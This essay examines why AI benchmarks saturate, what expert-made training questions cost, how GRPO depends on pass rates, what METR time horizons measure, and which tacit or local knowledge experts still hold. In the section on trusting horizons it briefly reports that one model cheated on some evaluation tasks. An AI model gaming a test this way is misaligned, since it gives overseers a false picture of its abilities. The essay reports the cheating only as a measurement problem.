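Test makers can keep ahead of models by asking for more obscure knowledge, and Humanity's Last Exam does this to some extent. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* gives an idea of how much. It started with 144 of the exam's text-only physics questions with exact answers and discarded 45 that needed no chain of physical reasoning, such as questions about the exponents in a little-known theory.

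If the exam is hard because it asks for obscure facts, models should do best in the subjects where facts matter least. *Trust but Verify* (2026) found roughly this pattern when it had GPT-5.5 answer 513 of the questions while Gemini 3.1 Pro challenged its answers. The pair got 61 percent right in mathematics, 52 percent in computer science and 41 percent in biology and medicine. They did worst in physics, at 27 percent, but there were only 37 physics questions, and the answer key is known to be unreliable in that subject.

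Letting a model look things up helps only somewhat, whereas it should also help a great deal if missing facts are the main obstacle. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 percent on *Humanity's Last Exam* without tools and 64.7 percent with web search, code and other tools, according to a copy of Anthropic's results. The questions were meant to resist searching, so the main obstacle could still be rare facts that are hard to find online.

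The other way to keep a test hard is to set longer tasks. Several newer tests do this, and they have fewer tasks because long ones are laborious to write. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of professional work in fields such as chip design, law and finance. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis enlisted 14 specialised data partners to produce the test's 206 tasks. Terminal-Bench Science has only 70 tasks, each a research workflow that domain experts wrote and reviewed.

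Long tasks alone haven't kept expert-written tests hard. On Terminal-Bench Science, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4 percent, and GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, scored 64.6 percent. Anthropic's scores rose similarly, from 21.4 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 52.6 percent for Fable 5.1. The benchmark's tasks are long, but software can check each result, so developers can let a model practise similar work as often as they like.

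Scores on other tests hardly changed over the same period. On HealthBench Professional, which is scored using physicians' rubrics, OpenAI's models went from 60.5 to 63.4 percent, and Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Fable 5.1 scored barely one point higher than Fable 5. All these figures come from OpenAI's launch table and cover only two pairs of models. They suggest that how long a test stays hard depends less on how long the work takes than on how easily someone can tell good work from bad, since scores rose fastest where the work could be checked automatically.

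The newest models still fail at long tasks that are hard to check this way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on actual tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

A test can also stay hard without requiring expert knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) consists of 544 elementary prompts, and the five best models answer 96 to 98 percent of them correctly on a single try. When a model must succeed on all four attempts, which include close variants of the same task, the average for those five falls to 85.8 percent. Dynabench described the same problem six years earlier. As with the IKEA questions, people can find such gaps without professional training.

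### Leaks, shortcuts and closed questions

High scores can exaggerate what models know, because the models may have seen the questions before. The 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam are public, and people discuss them online. The organisers keep a separate set private to detect models that have memorised the public questions, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*. When Anthropic tests models with web access, it blocks pages known to discuss the exam and marks an answer wrong if the model retrieved it from one.

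GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second version from flaws published between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 percent on the new version. The recent flaws may also have been harder to exploit, but Astra had evidently not mastered the subject despite its perfect score on the first test.

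FrontierMath shows less sign of leaking, even though OpenAI funded it and has access to most of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see with those it couldn't. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second, the opposite of what a leak would produce, although the groups were too small for the difference to mean much. It also solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently by using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know about the preprint. Experts judge difficulty partly by what they have read, so they can overestimate how hard a problem will be for a model with access to more.

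Models have nearly finished Tier 4. Epoch AI also runs a collection of unsolved problems, and models have begun to prove results of this kind too. Mathematicians have no answers to write down for these problems, so they contribute by choosing ones worth solving.

Most fields are a long way from that position, and a high score on closed questions is not enough to reach it. *Nature*'s version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper claims only that high scores would suggest expert-level ability on "closed-ended academic questions". GPT-6 Astra answers almost every question correctly on GPQA Diamond, which includes biology, but in the same launch table it scores 60.3 percent on LifeSciBench and 37.1 percent on GeneBench Pro, two tests of work in the life sciences. A biologist writing more questions in GPQA's style would now struggle to find one the model fails, but she could still find plenty wrong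 with how it handles a laboratory's data.

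## Why does each useful question cost more to find?

If a biologist writes ten questions and the model fails only one, a developer who pays for her time pays for all ten to get one useful question. If the developer pays only for questions the model fails, she does the rest of the work unpaid. Outlier, for example, paid circe's friend nothing when the model solved his problem quickly. Experts who keep losing hours this way will eventually want more money or stop.

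Let *c* be the cost of drafting one question and *e* the failure rate, the share of the expert's questions that the model gets wrong. On average she needs 1/*e* drafts to find one failure. Someone else then checks that the model was really wrong, at a cost of *v*. The cost of a useful question is therefore

*c*/*e* + *v*.

Suppose drafting a question costs $50, or half an hour of a specialist's time at $100 an hour. This price and the other inputs to the worked examples below are illustrative, except where a named test supplied them. If the model fails 40 percent of the drafted questions, drafting costs $125 per useful question. At a failure rate of 10 percent it costs $500, and at 2 percent it costs $2,500.

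The drafting cost of finding a question the model gets wrong rises slowly at first and then very fast. It rises by $375 as the model goes from 60 to 90 percent correct. Going from 98 to 99 percent adds $2,500, although few users would notice the improvement.

An expert can hold the cost down for a while. The failure rate depends on the questions she tries as well as on the model, so she can concentrate on topics where she has seen it fail. She can also lower *c* by testing the core of an idea before spending time on the wording. Neither method changes how the cost depends on the failure rate. If her choice of topics doubles the failure rate, the cost falls by half, but it returns to its earlier level when the failure rate next halves.

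### Wrong answer keys

The formula assumes that every apparent failure is real, but some come from mistakes in the answer key, as the audits of Humanity's Last Exam showed.

Suppose an expert writes 1,000 questions, and 3 percent of her answer keys are wrong. The model appears to fail all 30 of those questions. As it improves, it fails fewer of the other 970, but the 30 false failures remain.

| Model's failure rate | Genuine failures | Wrong keys | Wrong keys as a share of apparent failures |
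|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 388 | 30 | 7% |
| 10% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 2% | 19 | 30 | 61% |

So an expert who stays equally careful can go from supplying mostly good questions to mostly bad ones just because the model improved. This calculation slightly overstates the problem, since a model sometimes shares the expert's misconception and gives the same wrong answer.

Humanity's Last Exam suggests that 3 percent is a plausible figure. About 19 percent of attempts beat the models, and experts would dispute about 15 percent of the answers in the public exam. If review removed good and bad questions at the same rate, about 3 percent of all attempts both beat the models and had a disputable answer. Reviewers presumably caught some of the bad questions, so the original rate was probably higher.

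Checking answer keys helps, but it has to improve as the model does. If a reviewer catches 80 percent of the wrong keys and approves every good question, six wrong keys remain. Those six make up 1.5 percent of the approved questions when the model's failure rate is 40 percent, but almost a quarter when it is 2 percent.

Wrong keys also raise the cost of checking, because the developer pays to check every apparent failure, real or not. At a failure rate of 2 percent, each useful question requires about two and a half checks. If a check costs $200, a useful question costs about $3,100 in total.

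### When practice on a question stops helping

A useful question doesn't stay useful. For example, once all eight answers to Anna's question scored 1.0, practising on it would no longer help.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares a model's answers to the same question. It subtracts the average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the scores' standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If seven of eight answers are right, each right answer gets about +0.35 and the wrong one about −2.5. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every answer gets zero.

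A model's pass rate on a question, *p*, is the chance that one attempt is right. If each attempt scores 1 or 0, the variance of the score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5 and falls to zero when the model always passes or always fails. The chance that eight attempts all get the same score is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸.

| Pass rate | Variance of the score | Chance that all eight attempts score alike |
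|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 66% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 92% |

*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) shows that the chance of a group's scores differing is what matters under GRPO. Because the software divides by the spread of the scores, a group with one right answer carries the same total weight as a group split evenly. A question the model gets right about 95 percent of the time still carries full weight in training when the scores differ, but with eight attempts that happens only about a third of the time.

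The formula predicts what happens in training fairly well. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 901 questions through five training runs that discarded any group of attempts with identical scores. The share of groups kept correlated at 0.82 with the formula's prediction from each question's starting pass rate. The hardest questions lost 68 percent of their groups and the easy ones lost 21 percent, so an expert can waste effort by making questions too hard as well as too easy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the extreme case, using 190 mathematics problems on which all 512 of a small model's attempts had scored alike. When the model trained on those problems, the learning signal vanished, and the main remaining influence was a term that keeps the model close to its starting version.

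So, at least for this kind of training, a useful question must also be one the model sometimes gets right. If the model never gets it right, the expert can still write out a full answer for the model to imitate, but that takes her longer.

The condition also means that a wrong answer key does harm only when the model occasionally makes the same error, because training then rewards that error. If the model never gives the answer in the key, all its attempts score zero and GRPO ignores the question, so the developer has only wasted money.

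### Choosing questions by pass rate

Researchers have built many methods around this arithmetic. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) lists some that pick questions in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*) or look for pass rates near one half. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) describes another that uses a few attempts to estimate each question's pass rate and saves the rest for questions with middling pass rates.

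*ReNCE* (2026) trains a model only on questions that the model currently gets wrong at least half the time, and it permanently drops any question with a pass rate above 80 percent. If a question starts at a pass rate of 50 percent and the model's chance of failing it halves every six months, the question would reach that limit after about eight months. Direct practice on the question would probably get it there much sooner.

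As questions become too easy for the model, computing costs rise along with the cost of expert time. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that discarding questions after the model has answered them is expensive, because the developer has already paid for the computing. In one comparison by Sha and colleagues, a standard method generated 8,256 answers to obtain the 3,840 it used. Choosing questions using a smaller model's results cut the number of generated answers to 7,381.

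Mixed scores don't guarantee that the model will improve. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) found that filtering questions by predicted pass rate increased the share of groups with mixed scores by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some. For one small model, aiming at a predicted pass rate of 85 percent worked as well as aiming at 50 percent. These experiments used small models and mostly mathematics, so they don't establish at what pass rate a frontier developer should retire a lawyer's question.

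A developer can keep a question useful for longer by paying for more attempts. At a 95 percent pass rate, using 64 attempts instead of eight cuts the chance that all get the same score from 66 percent to about 4 percent, at eight times the computing cost. Questions graded with rubrics also last longer, because eight long answers scored on 20 or 30 criteria will seldom tie exactly. The answers to Anna's tax question, for example, scored 0.6 or 1.0 instead of right or wrong. But the remaining differences may be grading errors, and dividing by a small spread magnifies them.

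Retired questions can also become useful again. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* describes some older methods that track how fast a model's performance on each task is rising or falling, so they return to tasks the model is forgetting.

### A closing date

We can use these costs to estimate roughly when the window will close. Let *V* now be the value of one useful question to the developer. If we leave out checking, the window closes when *c*/*e* reaches *V*, which happens when the failure rate *e* has fallen to *c*/*V*.

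Suppose the failure rate starts at *e*₀ and halves every *h* months. The number of halvings needed to get from *e*₀ to *c*/*V* is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, which gives

closing date = *h* · log₂(*V* · *e*₀ / *c*) months.

If a useful question is worth 50 times the cost of a draft, and the failure rate starts at 40 percent and halves every six months (*h*), then *V* · *e*₀ / *c* is 20. The failure rate must halve about 4.3 times to fall twentyfold, so the window closes after about 26 months. If a draft costs $50, the failure rate is then 2 percent and a failure costs $2,500 to find, which is as much as a useful question is worth.

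Doubling *V* adds only six months, because it pays for exactly one more halving. Cutting the drafting cost in half has the same effect. *V* is very hard for an outsider to estimate, but even a tenfold error moves the date by only 20 months. Adding $200 checks and 3 percent wrong keys makes the date about two months earlier, if the checks catch every wrong key.

The formula is much more sensitive to *h*. The weekly output of the linguist who spoke to The Information roughly halved in a year, which would make *h* about 12 months if a falling failure rate was the only cause. For four public tests, the table shows the halving time implied by the fall in models' errors or losses, and the result of applying it to the same twentyfold margin.

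| Test | Errors or losses | Period | Implied *h* | Closing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 52.4% to 15.1% | 7 months | 4 months | 17 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 61% to 4% | 34 months | 9 months | 37 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 91.7% to 38.6% | 21 months | 17 months | 73 months |
| HealthBench Professional | 39.5% to 36.6% | 2 months | 18 months | 79 months |

None of these figures measures what a data vendor's experts would see. The GDPval figures count lost comparisons with professionals, the HealthBench figures count rubric points that models missed over a very short period, and errors in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam make models appear to improve more slowly than they do. But the spread shows how much the window depends on the pace of improvement. With identical prices and starting failure rates, it would last less than a year and a half at GDPval's pace and more than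 six years at HealthBench Professional's.

The failure rate may not fall by half at regular intervals either. New models arrive every few months and may bring a sharp drop in one subject and none in another. If models keep failing some group of questions however they are trained, *e* levels off, and the window stays open as long as that level is above *c*/*V*.

### Switching to longer tasks

The formula's weakest assumption is that the expert keeps writing the same kind of question. When short questions no longer stump the model, she can set longer tasks. These take more hours to write, so switching saves time per useful question only if the model's failure rate rises by a larger factor than the writing time.

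Suppose a long task costs $1,000 to draft and a short question costs $50. If the model fails half of the long tasks and 2 percent of the short questions, finding a failure costs $2,000 with long tasks, a fifth less than the $2,500 it costs with short questions. The long task may also be worth more, since practice on it can cover planning and error-correction as well as facts. But if the model soon fails only a quarter of the long tasks, the cost of finding a failure doubles to $4,000, and the expert has to lengthen the tasks again.

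METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long software tasks have to be before models fail half of them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, skilled contractors do them first, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed, and the point where the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon. The horizon is measured in the time people need, not the time the model takes, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

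The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026), and then grew faster than METR's own staff expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports Cotra's January 2026 guess that the horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months after the model that set the five-hour mark.

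METR's newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

Task length that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. An expert who needs 40-hour tasks to defeat the best model half the time today would need 400-hour tasks, or ten working weeks, by late 2027. If her drafting costs grow in proportion to task length and the value of a task stays the same, tasks now worth twenty times their cost would cost as much as they are worth in less than 16 months, compared with 26 months in the example with short questions.

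Neither condition has to hold. A person can describe a month-long software project in a day, so drafting a task may cost much less than doing it. But someone has to check that the task is possible and the scoring is fair, and the surest way is to do the task. METR itself had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January version, and estimated the rest. As for value, developers might pay ten times as much for a task that teaches a model to do a ten-week project. If value grows as fast as cost, lengthening tasks can keep the window open indefinitely.

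### How far to trust the horizons

The measurements are least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most here. Cotra notes that the plausible range for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Before the November update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks took people that long. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. The November report added longer tasks, but most of the times people would need for them are estimates.

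The doubling time matters more to the cost of expert work than the exact number of hours, and it seems more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger contractors had worked on the harder tasks, which might change the trend.

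A task that takes a person twice as long is not always harder for a model, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming a steady relationship between length and difficulty. Between two and 30 minutes, extra length made almost no difference to difficulty. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Stretching a three-minute question into a half-hour one may take an expert ten times the work and produce hardly any more failures.

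An average failure rate of 50 percent also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Only the tasks with mixed results would have given GRPO anything to compare, so an expert would need to draft about three tasks to get a useful one, instead of the two that the failure rate implies. Running each task more than six times would turn up mixed results on some of the others.

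### Short tasks that are hard to check

Tasks must keep getting longer to challenge models only if they have clear instructions and results that software can score, as METR's older tasks do. Ordinary work often has neither, and models fail at ordinary tasks that take much less than a week.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's tests with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. Both measure the length of task at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. The test-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Some of the employees' requests may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum, and employees making quick requests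 may leave out context that a vendor's expert would include.

Even so, a 20 percent failure rate on quarter-hour tasks would suit an expert well. At $50 a draft, she would spend $250 to find each failure and would have no reason to write a ten-week project. But she would need somebody to decide whether each result was good enough, which moves the cost from finding failures (*c*/*e*) to judging results (*v*).

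METR faced this cost when it added tasks that depend on judgement to its November update. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research, and its staff scored the designs. None was good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Finding failures on such a task takes no searching, but every score takes the time of a researcher who knows what a good evaluation looks like. If she needs three hours at $100 an hour, each check costs $300, and a better model doesn't reduce that cost.

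## What do experts know that models have not yet learned?

Experts may know things that a model doesn't, and some of this knowledge is easier to write down than the rest. An anatomist who knows how many tendons a bone in a hummingbird's tail supports could write the number down in one line, and a model that read it could answer the question. A METR researcher who can recognise a good evaluation would have trouble writing down what she knows.

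Expert knowledge is unlikely to run out all at once. Rare published facts will probably run out first, then unwritten professional practice, then knowledge of a particular firm or place. Taste and newly created knowledge should last longest. A developer may stop paying for any of these while experts still have plenty to teach.

### Rare published facts

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, and it learns a fact that appears on thousands of pages much better than one that appears in a single monograph. In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) call rare cases the "long tail". They cite work by Kandpal and colleagues in which language models struggled to learn such facts, and work by Agarwal and colleagues in which people kept an advantage on rare diagnoses. Both studies predate the current models.

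A model with web search can look up facts it hasn't memorized, which is how the linguist lost his advantage on obscure theories and Indigenous languages. Search fails when the source isn't online, but scanning a book costs far less than hiring someone who has read it.

Few users will ask about any one rare fact, so it is seldom worth much to a developer. Because such facts also have a cheap substitute, this window should close first. Medicine is a partial exception because missing a rare disease can do great harm. Even there, a model may do badly because it has seen few scans of the disease, in which case hospital records would help more than a radiologist's recollections.

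### Practice that nobody has written down

Brendan Foody, whose company Mercor sells expert-made post-training data, said in his Conversations with Tyler interview that much legal practice exists only in lawyers' heads. He argued that a model will struggle with this knowledge unless it appears somewhere in the pretraining text or a legal expert puts it into post-training data.

His claim covers two situations. Some practice is unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write it down. A tax lawyer who always warns clients like Anna about a lapsing deadline could explain the habit in a sentence if someone asked, and having her write a rubric is a good way to get that explanation. Once the warning is in the rubric, she has passed on that piece of practice. Other practice is unwritten because the expert can't explain it, as when a lawyer senses that a contract may cause trouble but can't say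 why.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote about this second kind of knowledge in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), which starts from the observation that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance through a series of small movements, and she can ride perfectly well even if she doesn't know what they are or describes them wrongly. Polanyi argues that she attends to the ride as a whole and merely relies on the movements. If she concentrated on each movement instead, she would wobble.

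Recognising things works the same way. Polanyi describes a file of 550 facial features that the British police used to build a likeness from a witness's choices of eyes, lips and chins. The witness would know the man at a glance, but the assembled picture was only one clue among others. In diagnosis, too, medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but the lists are useless until the students have applied them at the bedside.

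Polanyi considered the objection that teachers do pass on such skills, so they must be able to put them into words. He replied that instructions always leave a gap, which pupils close by their own effort, discovering what the teacher couldn't tell them. He accepted that researchers can film a skilled worker and identify some of the movements, but a learner still has to find out how to combine them. Even an exact rule may not help. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from the rule Polanyi (1966) gives in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, which is to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance.

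Polanyi's argument about tacit knowledge limits what a teacher can state much more than what a pupil can pick up, so it doesn't show that models can't learn such knowledge. In a passage quoted in the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, Polanyi wrote that an apprentice who watches a master absorbs even rules the master doesn't consciously know. He also drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after some of the syllables. People soon began to anticipate the shocks, but when asked, they couldn't identify the syllables that came before them.

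They had learned from feedback, without a rule, which is roughly how reinforcement learning works. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) describes the resulting knowledge as stored in a model's parameters, where machines can copy it but people can't read it. So an expert can teach a model a skill without explaining it, but she has to perform it many times or judge many other attempts at it.

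A model can learn an expert's judgment from examples only if they contain the clues the expert uses. A doctor who taps a patient's chest goes by what she hears and feels, but her notes may record only what she concluded. A model trained on those notes gets the conclusion without the evidence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list perception, dexterity and reading faces and voices among the skills in which people still have an advantage. Models should therefore exhaust what experts can teach sooner in work that is fully recorded on a computer than in work that depends on being there in person.

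### Knowledge of a particular firm or place

Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He conceded that a well-chosen panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge available, but argued that people also rely on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which would be the hardest to gather in one place. His examples include a shipper who earns a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent who knows mostly about temporary opportunities.

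Hayek argued that a planner can't collect this knowledge, partly because it keeps changing. Goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, such as replacing a supplier who fails to deliver. Statistics don't solve the problem because they lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. His solution was to leave decisions to the person on the spot and let prices carry the little others need to know. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its users only have to see that it costs more.

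Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI could undo much of this argument because it makes existing records easier to use, extracts know-how from transcripts and recordings of experts at work, and finds patterns that no person would notice. For example, a shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now work that out from sales data. Hitzig may have a stake in this claim, since the slides for their September 2025 talk on the chapter list her affiliation as OpenAI as well as Harvard.

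Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a franchise's headquarters often holds the tacit knowledge, for example about marketing or supply chains, while local staff follow a manual. AI could pass that knowledge to franchisees and let them operate without headquarters. The economists disagree about who would gain, but both sides expect AI to make tacit knowledge easier to transfer.

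That doesn't make local knowledge worth buying for an AI developer. The fact that one client never reads past the first page is useful to only one law firm and may be out of date next month. The firm can give a model access to its files when there is work to do, which is cheaper than training the fact into a model that everyone uses. But access may not be enough, because files leave a lot out. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) reviews research on how organisations share expertise and concludes that writing knowledge down doesn't ensure that other people can apply it, since they may lack the context.

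An AI developer can, however, buy training that gives a model practice at finding and using local facts, a skill that is useful in every firm and doesn't go out of date when a client changes. Local knowledge in Hayek's sense will never run out, but AI companies will pay experts well only for teaching this general skill, which a model could eventually master.

### New knowledge

Pretraining stops at some date, and a model's weights contain nothing that people discovered or decided afterwards. Search fills part of the gap. If Congress changed the tax exclusion for home sales, a model could read the new law on the day it appeared. It would have more trouble working out how the law applies to awkward cases. The first lawyers to handle those cases might know the answer for months before anyone wrote about it.

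The amount of such knowledge for sale depends on how fast people create it and how long it stays unavailable to models. Suppose that tax lawyers work out 120 useful points a year and each takes three months to appear in print. At any moment, they know about 30 points that a model can't look up. If they start publishing within a week, that number falls to about two, even though they are learning as much as before.

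The people with the most valuable new knowledge may also have little reason to sell it to a data vendor. Hayek mentions traders who profit from local differences in commodity prices. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Mercor paid experts up to $200 an hour. That wouldn't tempt a trader who could make more by acting on what she knew.

In research, experts contribute partly by deciding what to look for. Polanyi thought that an inquiry begins with a vague sense that certain clues belong together, and that no rules could account for how a scientist finds a good idea for one. If he was right, a scientist couldn't put that sense into a rubric, though a model might still pick some of it up from records of which ideas worked. Models have begun to prove results that mathematicians hadn't, so people are no longer the only source of new knowledge.

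### Taste and the limits of a rubric

Tyler Cowen challenged Foody about taste, starting with poetry. Mercor had advertised for poets at $150 an hour, and Cowen asked exactly what data they would produce. Foody said it would be a rubric written by people who know what readers will love.

Cowen responded to that answer with an objection from Kant's *Critique of Judgment*. If no rubric can capture taste, then Foody is asking for something that the rubrics he sells can't contain. Cowen asked whether talk of taste was circular, a wish for a "free lunch" from outside the model.

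Foody did not defend the rubric. He suggested having people with taste compare pairs of responses instead, which is a good answer to the problem of putting taste into words. Choosing between two poems takes recognition, like picking a face out of a crowd, and Polanyi argued that people can recognise far more than they can describe.

It is less clear whose taste a model should learn. Cowen cited studies in which readers often preferred AI-generated poems that people with "taste" considered worse. Foody said the choice depends on the goal. He said Mercor generally thinks of the heaviest users of AI products, and that the AI companies have to strike the balance. Cowen doesn't much trust living poets and would rather have John Milton's opinion, which no vendor can get. Foody guessed that models would eventually learn the tastes of every era and match them to each user.

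Tastes differ and change, so nobody can write a final answer key. This is the main reason to expect models to take longer to learn taste than the other kinds of knowledge. Foody gave the same reason for thinking that law would take models a long time to learn. He expected Cass Sunstein's legal taste to be harder to teach a model than Sunstein's knowledge.

Learning taste from comparisons takes more expert judgements as a model improves. If judges prefer one style of letter 70 percent of the time, about 20 judgements are enough for the usual 95 percent margin of error to exclude an even split. If they prefer it only 55 percent of the time, it takes about 380. Two letters from a strong model will often be that close, and even experienced professionals agreed on only 71 percent of GDPval comparisons. A developer might reasonably decide that such a small difference isn't worth 380 expert judgements,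 particularly if most customers can't see it.

### Recording and re-enacting work

AI companies have put a lot of effort into collecting unwritten practice and knowledge of how firms operate. For example, Mercor's professionals invented a mining firm. Its forecasts don't describe any real company, but a model that searches through its emails and notes gets practice for searching through real ones.

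Mercor's founder, Foody (2026), argues in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune* that models can pass nearly any exam but get stuck on an entry-level employee's first task because they lack experience. He divides a training environment into the software, the tasks and the checks that decide whether the model succeeded. Mercor's experts write the tasks and checks, while Deeptune supplies the software, including copies of hundreds of business applications. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, compares these copies to a flight simulator in which agents practise using Excel, Salesforce and Slack.

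Real documents should be more realistic than invented ones, but their owners often refuse to share them. Foody told a conference in October 2025 that a bank such as Goldman Sachs may not want to help automate its own business, so AI companies hire people who used to work at such firms. According to Zeff, Foody thinks the knowledge in an employee's head belongs to the employee, though many employers would disagree. Mercor tells contractors not to upload documents from former workplaces, but Foody admitted some might do it anyway. Mercor was also looking for startup executives who could authorise access to a working codebase.

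A few months later, OpenAI and the vendor Handshake were asking contractors to submit real work from their past and current jobs. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (2026) says the purpose was to test models, while Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* also mentions training. Contractors had to include the original request, which turns an old presentation into a task with a finished answer. OpenAI gave them a tool for removing private information.

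Some companies now sell their records directly. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) describes a founder who got about $25,000 for his failed startup's code and expected perhaps $15,000 more for its files and messages. In August 2026, Google paid $10 million for the records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, outbidding Mercor. Brokers have quoted businesses between $350,000 and $1.8 million for internal files, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). Warmly, an AI startup, declined to sell when Mercor offered up to $300,000, according to *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 科创板日报.

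The same report explains the appeal with an ordinary IT fault. A ticket records that an employee can't log in, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email gives the solution, and the code repository shows the change. These records preserve the steps that a final write-up would omit, so a model can learn by watching, somewhat as Polanyi's apprentice did. Some AI researchers have started recording their own meetings and computer work for the same purpose, according to The Information.

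Records cost far less than experts. Google paid less than two cents per message for Spirit's archive, which includes 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages. A rubric that takes an expert ten hours at $100 an hour costs $1,000, so $10 million would buy only 10,000 of them. But an email archive has no scores, so someone still has to find a task in it, decide what a good result would be and write the checks used to score it. Surge AI buys company records to build environments with tasks and checks like these. Nick Heiner, who runs that work, says one company's Slack history can be worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars together if the conversations are varied and deep.

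So real records probably reduce the need for professionals to invent a company's correspondence, and increase the need for people who can turn it into tasks. Whether this keeps the window open longer depends on how fast models learn from those tasks. In the earlier example, the failure rate halved every six months and the window closed after about 26. If ready-made environments halve the cost of drafting a task, the window lasts about 32 months. But if they also make the failure rate halve every four months, it closes after about 21 months, sooner than it would have without them.

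No public evidence shows which effect is larger. As of October 2026, no company had released a test comparing training on real records with the alternatives. Foody himself expects people to "do things once". An investment banker, for example, would teach a model how to analyse a company instead of repeating the analysis for every client. If he's right, once a recording has taught models a task, experts no longer need to teach it, and the vendor has to find another task that models can't do.

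### How much work has no test

Models may still have many tasks to learn from experts. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 tests of AI agents with the US Department of Labor's list of occupations and the tasks in each. A language model matched the tests' prompts to the tasks, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it. By that standard, the tests cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5 percent.

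The tests reach 208 of 923 occupations, but an occupation counts if even one of its tasks is covered. They reach 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of the 89 for healthcare practitioners. They include many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any done by legal secretaries or court clerks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

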